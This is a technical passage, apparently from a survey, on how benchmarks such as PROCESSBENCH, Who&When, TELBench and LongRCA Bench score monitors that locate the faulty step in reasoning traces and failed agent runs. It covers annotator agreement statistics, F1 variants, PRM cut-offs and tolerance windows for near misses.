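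The biggest source of disagreement in the pilot was how to treat exploratory reasoning, which the team then settled with a rule. In the main study, they compared the physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. For 79.3% of the solutions that both sets covered, the labels agreed on whether there was an error. Where both sets identified a step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for uniform guessing.

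Agreement can be much higher. Qi and colleagues had three annotators label the critical step in each failed agent run, and pairs of annotators agreed 91.2% of the time on customer-service runs and 66.7% on coding runs. But the annotators started from steps that language models had proposed, and they could see details of how the run had failed. Both may have made agreement more likely. Even so, in some coding runs no two annotators chose the same step.

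The lowest overlap comes from In and colleagues, who gave their three annotators no common viewpoint. Of the steps that at least one annotator marked, all three marked only 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These figures aren't comparable with the pairwise ones, because annotators could mark as many steps as they liked. An annotator who marks many minor faults lowers the overlap even if all three agree on the worst fault.

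Zhang and colleagues report that each of the three experts who labelled Who&When marked between 15% and 30% of their own annotations as uncertain. Some of that uncertainty may come from the logs. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 runs, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure, because the logs record what the agents wrote but not the prompts and context they received. In one case they re-ran the system to recover the missing inputs, which largely resolved the ambiguity where adding annotators would not have.

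Agreement between annotators also does not show that a label is right. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares labels with a measured curve of the agent's chances of success over the run. A software engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 separately labelled 30 failed runs and gave the same answer for 15. The engineer named a step in 23 runs. Only 2 of those steps were in the interval that the curve marks as decisive, and 10 came after the point of no return. The test was small and had only one human annotator, but it suggests that people reading a log may notice a failure well after it has happened.

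### Correcting agreement for chance

Two annotators who picked steps at random would sometimes agree, and more often in a short trace. Coefficients of the kappa family correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. For the human and model labels in the physics study, kappa is (0.514 − 0.151) / (1 − 0.151), or 0.43. Qi and colleagues use Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, and get 0.91 for customer-service runs and 0.67 for coding runs. These values are almost the same as the raw percentages because two annotators are unlikely to pick the same step of a long run by chance. The correction matters more for five-step solutions to school problems.

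Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If every mismatch counts the same, answers of step 5 and step 6 disagree as much as answers of step 5 and step 12. Squaring the difference between the step numbers accounts for the degree of disagreement, so the first pair counts 1 and the second 49. Chen and colleagues report an alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. They also write that they divided the runs among their three annotators in that round, so it is unclear how many runs more than one person labelled.

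Both coefficients assume that annotators label the same units. If annotators mark the start and end of each faulty passage themselves, there is no common list of steps to compare. Krippendorff devised another version of alpha for this case. Where two annotators' passages overlap, it adds the squared distance between their starts to the squared distance between their ends. Where one annotator marks a passage wholly inside a stretch the other left blank, it uses the squared length of the passage. It then compares the total with the total expected if the annotators had placed their passages at random.

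On the worksheet, suppose one annotator marks steps 5 to 8 and step 11, and another marks only steps 6 to 8. The overlapping passages start one step apart and end at the same step, so they add 1² + 0² = 1 to the disagreement. The unmatched mark on step 11 adds another 1. If the second annotator had missed part (a) entirely, steps 5 to 8 would have added 4² = 16. Lengths can also be measured in characters, and then dividing the trace into different steps doesn't change the coefficient. Because the lengths are squared, one long passage can outweigh several short ones.

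### Turning disagreement into a label

A coefficient measures how reliable the annotations are, but a benchmark still needs a reference to score against. For each trace in a set, for example, 60% of qualified experts might name step 5 and 40% might name step 6, with nothing in the text to show which is right.

If one expert labels each trace, a monitor does best by always naming step 5, which scores 60% on average. Using the majority label of three experts raises this maximum average score to 64.8%, and using five experts raises it to 68.3%. With enough experts, the majority would almost always choose step 5, and the maximum would approach 100%. The score would then measure how well a monitor predicts the more popular answer, which may not be the better one.

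**Discarding disputed traces.** PROCESSBENCH's rule wouldn't remove any of these traces, because when five experts choose between two answers, at least three must agree. The rule removes a solution only if the five give at least three different answers. That happened with nearly all of the discarded 30% of solutions, even though the experts had the reference solution in front of them.

Among the Omni-MATH solutions with errors that were kept in the dataset, 25.6% needed four experts to settle the label and 26.6% needed five. An expert picked at random from those who labelled such a solution therefore matched the final label about 83% of the time, compared with 90% for GSM8K. Both figures are inflated because the experts' own votes decided the label. A monitor that scored 90% on the Omni-MATH errors would match the labels more often than the experts who produced them.

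Discarding disputed traces raises scores because it removes labels that would have marked reasonable answers as wrong, and because it removes traces that are hard to judge. Suppose 70 of 100 traces are clear and 30 are disputed, and a monitor is right on 80% of the clear ones and 40% of the disputed ones. It scores 68% on the full set and 80% once the disputed traces are removed, even though the monitor itself hasn't improved. Experts agreed least on hard problems and on solutions with errors, so those were probably discarded most often. Zheng and colleagues had good reason not to publish labels that lacked the support of three experts, but a monitor in use will also have to judge disputed traces.

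Some teams resolve disagreements about an error into a single label. Zhang and colleagues kept their uncertain cases and discussed each one until all three experts agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. Yeadon and colleagues had their lead author resolve disputes without seeing which side had proposed which label. The lead author decided the label for 42 of the 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that had a right answer but faulty reasoning. Those 24 are the most interesting group, and their labels depend most on one person's judgement.

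Forcing annotators to choose one step keeps the hard traces, but it hides the highest score a monitor could reach, since a forced label looks the same as an obvious one. If every uncertain label in Who&When were a coin toss between two steps, a perfect monitor would score between 85% and 92.5%. In and colleagues argue that models do badly on such benchmarks largely because only one answer is counted as correct. But the labels that the experts called uncertain can't explain most of the shortfall on Who&When. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested named the right step in only 14.2% of runs, far below even 85%.

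**Accepting a set of steps.** If the label in the example is {5, 6}, either answer is right and the ceiling is 100%, but a random guess is also twice as likely to succeed. Liang and colleagues record a critical step and a span of acceptable steps around it. The annotator chooses this span for each run, whereas a fixed tolerance window is the same for every run. Only one annotator labels each run, so the span reflects one person's judgment, with no second opinion on whether it is too wide. A span also can't represent a dispute between distant steps. If experts were divided between steps 5 and 11 of the worksheet, a span covering both would also accept steps 9 and 10, which contain no error.

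An evaluator could instead score a monitor's answer by the share of experts who chose the same step. If 60% of experts chose step 5 and 40% chose step 6, the monitor scores 0.6 for answering step 5 and 0.4 for answering step 6. The highest possible score is then 0.6, unless the evaluator divides each score by the largest share, which gives 1 for step 5 and 0.67 for step 6.

MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, extends this idea to whole rankings. It labels each run with a list of the steps that annotators faulted, ranked by consensus rate, the share of annotators who faulted each step. To get a comparable ranking from a model, In and colleagues query it three times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and rank the steps by how many of the answers include them.

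They compare the two rankings using normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from the evaluation of search engines. In its linear form, the step in position k of the model's ranking earns its consensus rate r(k), discounted by position:

DCG = sum of r(k) / log₂(k + 1)

Dividing by the DCG of the ideal ranking gives a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose three annotators read the worksheet. All three mark step 5, two mark step 11 and one marks step 6. The ideal ranking is 5, 11, 6, and its DCG is 1 + 0.667/1.585 + 0.333/2 = 1.587. The worksheet's monitors don't rank their flags, so we rank them in step order. C scores 0.943, A scores 0.630, D scores 0.436 and B scores 0.391. D beats B even though it flags every step, because wrong flags lower the score only by pushing correct ones further down the ranking. In and colleagues also report a version that counts only the first five places,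 which lowers D's score to 0.244 and leaves the others unchanged.

The version of nDCG also changes how real models rank against each other. On runs by the hand-built agent team, GPT-5.1 comes fifth of six models if only the first five places count and credit rises steeply with consensus. It comes second if the whole ranking counts and credit rises linearly with consensus. All six models beat a random ranking on both versions.

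A monitor can in principle get a perfect score, because it no longer has to guess which of several reasonable answers is the label. But it still has to rank the steps in the same order as these three annotators. More than half of the ranked steps were marked by only one annotator, so another panel would probably have marked some different steps.

A single mark could reflect a reasonable view of how the agent should have worked, or it could be a slip. In and colleagues mostly favor the first explanation, and they cite as further support that GPT-5.1 names different steps on different runs. But they also write that repeated runs of one model mainly capture random variation, so some of the human marks may be random too. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes separating the variation in labels into parts that come from the item, the annotator and the context. That requires each annotator's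 answers, which benchmarks with one agreed label per trace usually don't publish. The reasons that MP-Bench's annotators wrote down allow a more direct check, because a mark is a mistake if the annotator's reason depends on misreading the log, even when the task allows several perspectives.

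## How step-level claims are scored today

Most benchmarks use one reference answer per trace, even when that answer is open to doubt, and count exact matches. Depending on the benchmark, the reference answer is the position of the first wrong step, the label of every step, or the set of wrong steps.

### PROCESSBENCH's F1

The F1 that Zheng and colleagues report combines two accuracies. E is the share of flawed solutions on which a monitor names the exact first wrong step, and C is the share of clean ones on which it outputs −1, for no error:

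F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

A monitor that is right on 50% of flawed solutions and 90% of clean ones gets a score of 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.643, usually written as 64.3. This is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. Their ordinary average would be 70.

A monitor scores zero if it never flags anything, because E is then zero, or if it flags a step in every solution, because C is then zero. Some models come close to these extremes. On the school math problems in GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every clean solution but found the first error in only 15.5% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 26.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted only 6.2% of clean solutions but found the first error in 44.4% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 10.9.

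Unlike plain accuracy, the score also doesn't depend on how many of the solutions are flawed. A monitor that always answered −1 would be right on about 48% of the GSM8K solutions but only 24% of those from Omni-MATH, where more of the solutions contain an error.

The name "F1" is misleading because E and C are not precision and recall. On 100 flawed and 100 clean solutions, the monitor with 50% and 90% identifies the right step in 50 flawed solutions and wrongly flags 10 clean ones. If it flags nothing in the other 50 flawed solutions, 50 of its 60 flags are right, and an ordinary F1 over flags would be 62.5. If it flags a wrong step in each of those 50 instead, only 50 of its 110 flags are right, and the ordinary F1 would be 47.6. The PROCESSBENCH score is 64.3 in both cases.

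Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) confuse the two F1 scores in *MPBench*, a benchmark of reasoning about images and text. They describe PROCESSBENCH as using a "negative F1 score", which means the ordinary F1 for wrong steps. (*MPBench* is unrelated to MP-Bench, the benchmark by In and colleagues.)

### From step scores to a step number

When a PRM's prediction is the first step that scores below a cut-off, raising the cut-off can only move the prediction earlier or leave it unchanged. Accuracy on clean solutions therefore never improves as the cut-off rises. Accuracy on flawed solutions tends to rise and then fall, because a low cut-off misses the first error and a high one flags a correct step before it.

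For two PRMs from the company Skywork, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K and used it on all four problem sets. This inflates the GSM8K scores, since the same solutions were used for tuning and testing, and puts the PRMs at a disadvantage on the other sets. When the researchers chose the best cut-off for each set separately, as an upper bound, the larger PRM's F1 on OlympiadBench rose from 22.9 to 27.1. Almost all of the gain came from clean solutions, where accuracy rose from 31.9% to 48.1%, compared with 17.9% to 18.9% on flawed ones. With the cut-off tuned on school mathematics, the PRM had flagged too many correct steps in harder problems. Even so, its average F1 over the four sets rose by less than two points, so a badly chosen cut-off explains little of this PRM's weakness.

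The rule that produces the step scores matters too. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, study PRMs that learn only from whether final answers are right. Such a PRM compares two copies of a language model, one trained on those outcomes and one left as it was. Its score for a piece of text is

score = σ(β × sum of log(p_trained / p_reference))

where the sum runs over the tokens, p is the probability each copy gives to a token, β is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

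The sum can start at the beginning of the solution or at the beginning of the current step. Suppose β is 1 and the first three steps contribute 2, 1 and −1.5. The total at step 3 is 1.5 if the sum starts at the beginning of the solution, which gives a score of 0.82. The total is −1.5 if the sum covers step 3 alone, which gives 0.18. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same trained model flags step 3 only when that step is scored alone. Gao and colleagues found that scoring each step alone gave a higher PROCESSBENCH F1 for every PRM of this kind that they tested.

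Critic models name a step directly, so they need no cut-off, but their scores depend on how many answers the evaluator collects. Zheng and colleagues asked each open model eight times and took the majority answer. They also reported results with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token and gives one answer. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, averages 71.5 with voting and 49.1 with greedy decoding, which moves it from first place among the open models to fifth. Voting lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 14.1 to 5.1. This model usually flags a step even in clean solutions, so taking the majority removes its occasional correct answer of −1, which means "no error".

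This affects one of the main findings, that QwQ-32B-Preview was competitive with GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 61.9 with a single greedy answer, 10 points below QwQ with voting and 13 points above QwQ without it.

### How false alarms add up

A monitor that judges steps one by one can have a low error rate per step and still wrongly flag most long, error-free solutions. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another. An error-free solution with n steps passes only if every step passes, which happens with probability 0.98ⁿ. That probability is 81.7% for 10 steps, 66.8% for 20, and under 5% for the 150 steps that a long-reasoning model can produce. To pass 95% of error-free 20-step solutions, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one correct step in 400.

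False alarms also lower accuracy on flawed solutions, because a false alarm before the first error becomes the prediction. If the first error is at step k and the monitor catches a wrong step with probability r, it correctly identifies step k with probability 0.98^(k−1) × r. With r = 0.8, E is 73.8% and F1 is 77.5 for 10-step solutions with the first error at step 5. For 20-step solutions with the first error at step 10, E falls to 66.7% and F1 to 66.7, even though the monitor is equally good at judging each step. Splitting solutions into more steps has a similar effect if the false-alarm rate per step stays the same.

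In practice, false alarms probably aren't independent, since some solutions are confusing throughout. If false alarms cluster in a few solutions, more of the others pass. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per step, anywhere from 80% to 98% of clean 10-step solutions could pass.

Longer solutions only partly explain why PRMs do badly on hard problems. The larger Skywork PRM accepted 82.9% of clean GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps. If false alarms are independent across steps, that implies a false-alarm rate of about 3.6% per step. At the same rate, it would accept about 73% of clean OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. It actually accepted 31.9%, which implies a rate of about 12% per step. Most of the drop therefore comes from worse judgement of individual steps or from the cut-off.

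### PROCESSBENCH scores since 2024

The table gives the average F1 over the four problem sets for some of the monitors that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024 and for three later PRMs. The scores for the two PRMs from 2025 come from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025).

| Monitor | Kind | Year of result | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | critic model | 2024 | 87.9 |
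| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 2025 | 73.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, eight votes | critic model | 2024 | 71.5 |
| PathFinder-PRM-7B | PRM | 2025 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | critic model | 2024 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 2024 | 56.5 |
| IPVRM, based on Qwen3-8B | PRM | 2026 | 45.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 2024 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 2024 | 31.5 |

In 2024, the open PRMs did worse than the best critic models, and the gap widened on harder problems. o1-mini scored 93.2 on GSM8K and 82.4 on Omni-MATH, while Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 and 21.0. Zheng and colleagues partly attribute the PRMs' weakness to their training labels. Math-Shepherd, for example, learned from estimates of how often a step led to the right answer, but on hard problems a right answer often follows from faulty steps. Their own PRM, trained on human-labelled steps, averaged 56.5, higher than the other PRMs.

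PathFinder-PRM, from Pala and colleagues, first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error and whether it contradicts something earlier, then uses both predictions to score the step. IPVRM, a PRM from Gao and colleagues, learns to predict from each partial solution whether the final answer will be right. Its score of 45.6 is modest, but it needs no step labels, and an older method of the same kind scored 42.2 with the same base model.

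The 87.9 came from a small reasoning model from 2024, and the leading general models of late 2026 can probably exceed it because they are much stronger. It is less clear how much higher a score can meaningfully go, because on flawed Omni-MATH solutions o1-mini named the labelled step 74.8% of the time, not far below a single expert's roughly 83%.

A PRM with a higher F1 isn't necessarily more useful. Gao and colleagues trained versions of IPVRM that gave more weight to the early or the late parts of solutions. On their smallest Qwen model, the early version had the best PROCESSBENCH average (40.1, against 39.1 for equal weights and 37.2 for the late version). The order reversed when the task was to pick the best of several complete solutions. The late version picked correctly 46.5% of the time and the early version 43.1%.

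### Scores over every step

PRMBench, a 2025 benchmark with 83,456 labelled steps, scores the label of every step. According to Pala and colleagues, its PRMScore combines an F1 for wrong steps with an F1 for right steps. Xu and colleagues use the same idea in MPBench and weight the two equally:

score = 0.5 × F1 on wrong steps + 0.5 × F1 on right steps

F1 on right steps measures how well the steps a monitor leaves unflagged match the steps that are right. In the worksheet, seven steps are right. Monitor A leaves 11 steps unflagged, including all seven, so its precision on right steps is 7/11, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.778.

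The step accuracy that Fan and colleagues use in AgentProcessBench is simpler:

step accuracy = steps with a matching label / all steps

The table applies these scores to the worksheet, where no step has AgentProcessBench's neutral label, and adds a monitor that flags nothing.

| Monitor | F1, wrong steps | F1, right steps | Average of the two | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.778 | 0.556 | 0.667 |
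| B | 0.889 | 0.933 | 0.911 | 0.917 |
| C | 0.889 | 0.933 | 0.911 | 0.917 |
| D | 0.588 | 0.000 | 0.294 | 0.417 |
| No flags | 0.000 | 0.737 | 0.368 | 0.583 |

D, which flags everything, beats A when only wrong steps are scored, but including right steps correctly puts it last on both combined scores. However, the combined scores also give substantial credit to a monitor that flags nothing, and more when errors are rare. On a 100-step trace with one wrong step, that monitor would have a step accuracy of 99% and an average F1 of almost 0.5. None of these scores separates B from C.

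The choice of benchmark can change which PRM looks better. PathFinder-PRM-7B beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench, 67.7 to 65.5, but loses on PROCESSBENCH, 69.5 to 73.5. The difference in scoring methods is only one possible reason, because PRMBench also tests for other faults, such as redundant steps and circular reasoning. MPBench provides more direct evidence because it tests the same models on finding the first error and on finding all errors. Qwen2.5-VL-72B outscored the much smaller InternVL2.5-8B on finding all errors, 65.2 to 56.9, but scored lower on finding the first error, 24.8 to 36.7.

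AgentProcessBench reports a first-error accuracy alongside step accuracy:

first-error accuracy = runs where the first step labelled wrong matches / all runs

A run also counts as a match if neither the monitor nor the human labels contain a wrong step. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with extended reasoning did best on both scores, with a step accuracy of 81.6% and a first-error accuracy of 65.8%. Fan and colleagues report both because they measure different things. First-error accuracy counts each run once. Step accuracy pools the steps of all runs, so long runs count for more, and one early error can account for many wrong labels because later steps depend on it.

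They suggest that the gap exists because the root of a chain of errors is harder to recognize than its consequences. That may be true, but the scoring would produce a gap anyway. A monitor can miss the first error by misjudging a single step, as Monitor B does despite getting 11 of 12 steps right. Step accuracy can also be lower than first-error accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of question-answering tasks with many short, error-free runs, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct had a step accuracy of 34.6% and a first-error accuracy of 53.6%. Calling a correct step neutral lowers step accuracy but doesn't affect first-error accuracy.

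### Exact scores for agent runs

Who&When uses the strictest scoring. Every run failed and has one decisive error, and a prediction is right if it names the step where that error occurred. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model as the monitor. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error.

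Their headline figure of 14.2% for the best method, which reads each run step by step, is an average over four settings with very different results. Using GPT-4o, the method identified the right step in 25.5% of runs by automatically assembled agent teams when the model was given the correct answer to the task, and in 15.3% when it wasn't. For runs by the hand-built team Magentic-One, the figures were 7.0% with the answer and 8.8% without it. The average counts the four settings equally, although there are more than twice as many runs by automatically assembled teams as by Magentic-One. Weighted by the number of runs, it would be about 16.5%.

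In step-by-step reading, the first false alarm ends the search, so the risk of a wrong answer grows with each step before the real error. The automatically assembled teams never take more than 10 steps, while the longest Magentic-One runs have 130. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell with length for all three methods, especially steeply for step-by-step reading, and was nearly zero on the longest runs. They attribute such failures mainly to the difficulty of finding things in long contexts, but a small false-alarm rate at each step would also make accuracy fall with length.

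By 2026, the scores were much higher. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, reached 46.0% on the automatically assembled teams and 29.1% on Magentic-One, where the best result in the 2025 paper was 13.8%, from OpenAI's o1. Their method has four stages:

1. Without seeing the intermediate steps, a model sets out what a sound run should look like. It then summarizes the log at several levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps.
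2. It labels how these steps depend on one another, to separate steps that introduced an error from steps that inherited one.
3. It keeps the three strongest candidates and asks of each whether correcting it would have led to the right result.
4. It compares its choice with the two steps on either side.

In the comparison, FALAT's strongest rival on the first kind of run was Claude Sonnet 4 reading the whole log at once (38.8%). On the Magentic-One runs it was AgentTracer-8B, a specially trained model (20.7%). FALAT's best score on each kind of run came from a different underlying model. With MiniMax 2.5 it scored 46.0% on the first kind and 25.9% on Magentic-One, and with DeepSeek V3.2 it scored 38.0% and 29.1%. There were only 58 Magentic-One runs, so each is worth 1.7 points and the standard error is about 6 points. The gap between 25.9% and 29.1% therefore means very little.

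TELBench, the benchmark of research agents by Wang and colleagues, scores a monitor's list of error spans by precision, recall and F1, averaged over runs. Because spans are larger than single actions, a monitor can be slightly imprecise about an error's location and still get credit, but it gets none for flagging the next span unless that span is also wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with DRIFT has the highest overall F1 (54.9) and the highest first-error accuracy (24.1%). DRIFT lists the claims an agent makes, checks whether anything in the run supports them, and traces where the agent relies on them later. Without it, the same model has an F1 of 21.9 and a first-error accuracy of 11.3%. Even with DRIFT, it finds the first error in only 12.0% of the 400 hardest runs. As in AgentProcessBench, good monitors can rank differently on the two scores. With DRIFT, GPT-5.4 has a higher F1 than DeepSeek-V3.2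 (52.5 vs. 50.5) but a lower first-error accuracy (20.8% vs. 23.7%).

Averaging over runs can make F1 lower than both precision and recall, which can't happen on a single run. On the easier runs, for example, Claude with DRIFT has an average precision of 63.0, recall of 67.3 and F1 of 60.0. This happens when a monitor flags too little in some runs and too much in others. If a monitor behaved like A on one worksheet and like D on another, its average precision would be 0.708, its average recall 0.6 and its average F1 only 0.461.

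Every run in TELBench and Who&When contains an error, so neither benchmark measures how often a monitor would blame a step in a run where nothing went wrong.

**Sets of steps.** In *SCOPE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an agent finds the errors in its own runs and trains on corrections to them. *SCOPE* scores the error-finding by precision, recall and F1 over sets of steps, and reports a micro-averaged F1, which pools all runs. Precision is the number of correct flags across all runs divided by the total number of flags, so runs with many flags count for more than they do in TELBench. A 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on annotated runs scored higher on this F1 than an untuned 7-billion-parameter model.

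Exact set match would be stricter, giving credit only if the flagged set equals the labelled set. All four worksheet monitors would score zero, including B and C, which each miss one labelled step.

### Near, far and silent

None of these scores measures how far the flagged step is from the actual error. A monitor that always flags the step right after the first error gets a PROCESSBENCH F1 of zero, the same as one that is always ten steps late or never flags anything.

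Scores over sets and labels give some credit to a late flag if it lands on another wrong step, as B's flags do, but a flag on a correct step lowers the score by the same amount wherever it is. If monitor A flagged step 4 of the worksheet instead of step 5, where the error is, its F1 on wrong steps would be zero, the same as for a flag on step 12. Its step accuracy would be 0.5 in both cases, lower than the 0.583 for a monitor that flags nothing.

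### The case for exact matching

Exact matching is simple and works for any monitor whose output can be turned into a step number, which is partly why Zheng and colleagues chose their task. Nobody has to decide how close is close enough, a choice that could favour one monitor over another. The scores are also easy to understand, since 60% means that the monitor named the labelled step in 60 traces out of 100.

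Exact matching also leaves little room for hedging. A monitor can't gain by naming a step near the middle of the trace, as it could on short traces if near misses earned partial credit. When exact matching is combined with accuracy on clean traces, monitors that always flag or never flag get no credit. This protection is weaker on benchmarks where every trace has an error, particularly if the errors tend to occur in the same place.

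The strongest argument comes from training. Being next to an error doesn't make a step partly wrong. If step 5 is the first error, step 4 is correct, and a trainer who penalizes it teaches the model to avoid a good move. Liu and colleagues apply their corrections only to the steps that the agent selects as errors, and they prove a bound on how much irrelevant selected steps can distort an update. The bound grows with the share of selected tokens that belong to irrelevant steps, but it doesn't depend on how far those steps are from the real error, so by this measure a near miss can do as much harm as a distant one.

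It is less certain how much this matters in practice. When Liu and colleagues replaced the targeted corrections with the same general advice at every step in their test on household tasks, success fell from 98.4% to 96.1%, a difference of three tasks out of 128. When training restarts from the flagged step, flagging a step too late does more harm than flagging one too early, but an exact score counts both equally as misses.

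Uncertain labels can still be good enough to rank monitors. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, in ways unrelated to how any monitor tends to err. Two monitors that would be right on 70% and 60% of traces with perfect labels then score about 56% and 48%. Both scores are too low, but the better monitor still ranks first. The ranking can be wrong when the labels err in a consistent direction. If annotators tend to name the step where an error becomes visible, one step after it was made, a monitor that does the same is marked correct on those traces, while a monitor that finds the true source is marked wrong.

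## Giving partial credit for a near miss

The easiest way to credit a near miss is to widen the target. Zhang and colleagues define a second version of their step accuracy that uses a tolerance window. If t* is the labelled step, a predicted step t counts as right when

|t − t*| ≤ k

On the worksheet, the first error is in step 5. Monitor B's earliest flag is on step 6, so it counts as correct with a window of one step. Monitor D's earliest flag is on step 1, so it counts as correct only with a window of at least four steps. Because D's earliest flag is always on step 1, it would count as correct with a four-step window whenever the first error is in the first five steps.

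Rafi and colleagues report tolerant scores for their method, FALAT, because a developer often needs to know only roughly where a run went wrong. The table gives FALAT's accuracy (%) on the 58 Magentic-One runs with three underlying models.

| Model | Exact | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 | ±4 | ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax 2.5 | 25.9 | 32.8 | 34.5 | 37.9 | 51.7 | 53.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.1 | 32.5 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 45.6 | 49.1 |
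| GPT-5.4-Mini | 22.2 | 22.4 | 25.9 | 32.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 |

The best model depends on the window. DeepSeek leads on exact matches and with windows of two and three steps, while MiniMax leads with windows of one, four and five. Most of these leads amount to one to three runs, so they are weak evidence that one model is better. MiniMax's score rises by more than that when the window widens from three to four steps, because its prediction was exactly four steps off in eight runs. It was one, two or three steps off in seven runs combined. Rafi and colleagues don't explain this jump. Magentic-One's logs can record one decision as several steps, which might produce such a pattern, but this is a guess.

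Rafi and colleagues conclude that when FALAT misses the exact step, it typically picks one close to it. The figures only partly support this. With MiniMax, FALAT came within five steps in 16 of the 43 runs where it missed the exact step.

### Average distance

With a five-step window, a claim that is five steps off earns full credit, but a claim that is six steps off earns none. Averaging the distance |t − t*| over all traces avoids this abrupt cutoff. On the worksheet, the distances are 0 for A and C, 1 for B and 4 for D.

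A few very large misses can dominate the average distance. Suppose one monitor identifies the exact step in nine traces and is 100 steps off in the tenth, while another is nine steps off every time. The second scores better, with an average distance of 9 rather than 10, although most users would much prefer the first.

The *LongRCA Bench* results, which cover 1,140 failed agent runs, show a similar pattern. All six methods in the table use DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ECHO combines the outputs of several model analysts, and RCTA, the benchmark's own method, retrieves suspicious steps and compares them with earlier instructions.

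| Method | Exact step (%) | Within 5 steps (%) | Average distance (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 7.6 | 19.9 | 55.9 |
| Step by step | 5.3 | 16.9 | 52.3 |
| Binary search | 3.4 | 13.3 | 61.7 |
| ECHO | 13.2 | 24.7 | 50.4 |
| FALAT | 2.8 | 12.5 | 66.6 |
| RCTA | 24.1 | 37.4 | 38.6 |

Reading the whole log at once beats reading step by step on both accuracy measures, but its answers are farther from the labeled step on average. RCTA identifies the exact step in nearly a quarter of the runs, but its answers are almost 39 steps off on average. Most of that average must come from runs in which its answer was far from the labeled step.

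A missing or invalid answer also has no distance from the incorrect step. The researchers count it as an error in both accuracies but leave it out of the average distance, so a monitor could improve its average by giving no answer on the hardest traces. The average can't cover traces without an error either, because they have no incorrect step to measure from.

A signed distance has the advantage of showing whether an answer is too early or too late. In 41 of the runs used to test RCTA's components, the labelled error was in an instruction that one agent gave another. RCTA's answer came after the labelled step in 40% of these runs, and its signed error averaged 24 steps late. Without the extra instruction records, RCTA answered too late in 60% of the runs, and the average rose to 32 steps. A tolerance window or an absolute distance would hide this tendency, which matters to a trainer who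 restarts from the flagged step.

### Five steps in short and long runs

LongRCA Bench uses exact matching as its main score because a fixed window covers very different shares of short and long runs. Run lengths can differ by a factor of ten or more. The median run has 10 steps in Who&When and 145 in LongRCA Bench. A window of five steps on either side of the label accepts six to ten of the possible answers in a 10-step run, depending on where the label is, but at most 11, or 8%, in a 145-step run. A wide window therefore makes guessing much easier in short runs, which is why Rafi and colleagues left runs of 10 steps or fewer out of their tolerant scores.

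The choice of window can also change which method scores highest. On Who&When, RCTA had the highest exact accuracy of the six methods (41.8%), but reading the whole log at once had the highest accuracy within five steps.

A window set as a share of the run's length would be too narrow for short runs and too wide for long ones. LongRCA Bench includes runs of 10 steps and runs of more than 700. A 5% window would be half a step in the shortest runs, which is the same as exact matching, and about 36 steps in the longest, which a developer would hardly call a near miss. How much extra work a near miss makes for a developer depends on how much text lies between the flag and the error, and neither the number of steps nor the share of the run measures that directly. A window of, say, 2,000 tokens would come closer and be less sensitive to how the run is divided into steps.

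Close disagreements were common enough to deserve special treatment in the pilot for the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, where more than a third of the disagreements about which step went wrong were between adjacent steps.

In the long agent runs of LongRCA Bench, by contrast, annotators who disagreed usually chose steps far apart. More than one annotator labeled 294 of the runs, giving 310 pairs of answers. The two annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and came within five steps of each other in 50.3%. Of the 185 pairs that disagreed, 31 (16.8%) were within five steps and 118 were more than 20 steps apart.

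Whether the annotators blamed the same agent explains much of this disagreement. The median gap was zero steps when they did and 42 steps when they blamed different agents. Their disagreements were mostly about what had caused the failure, and a tolerance window wide enough to cover disagreements of that kind would accept almost any answer.

The researchers also tested how much the choice of annotator affected the results. They rescored all six methods 10,000 times, each time picking one annotator's label at random for each of the 294 runs. The methods ranked in the same order as under the final labels in 98.4% of draws with exact matching, but in only 72.2% with a window of five steps. The window made the ranking more sensitive to uncertain labels, probably because it brought the weaker methods closer together. The three lowest accuracies were 6.1%, 3.7% and 1.0% with exact matching, and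 the corresponding accuracies with the window were 15.6%, 15.0% and 13.6%. RCTA came first in nearly every draw with either scoring method.

### Boundaries between topics

Researchers who mark where a news broadcast, meeting or article changes topic have dealt with near misses since the 1990s. *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (Ghinassi, Newell and colleagues, 2024) explains that accuracy and F1 penalize a boundary close to the true one too harshly, given that human annotators tend to disagree about the exact place.

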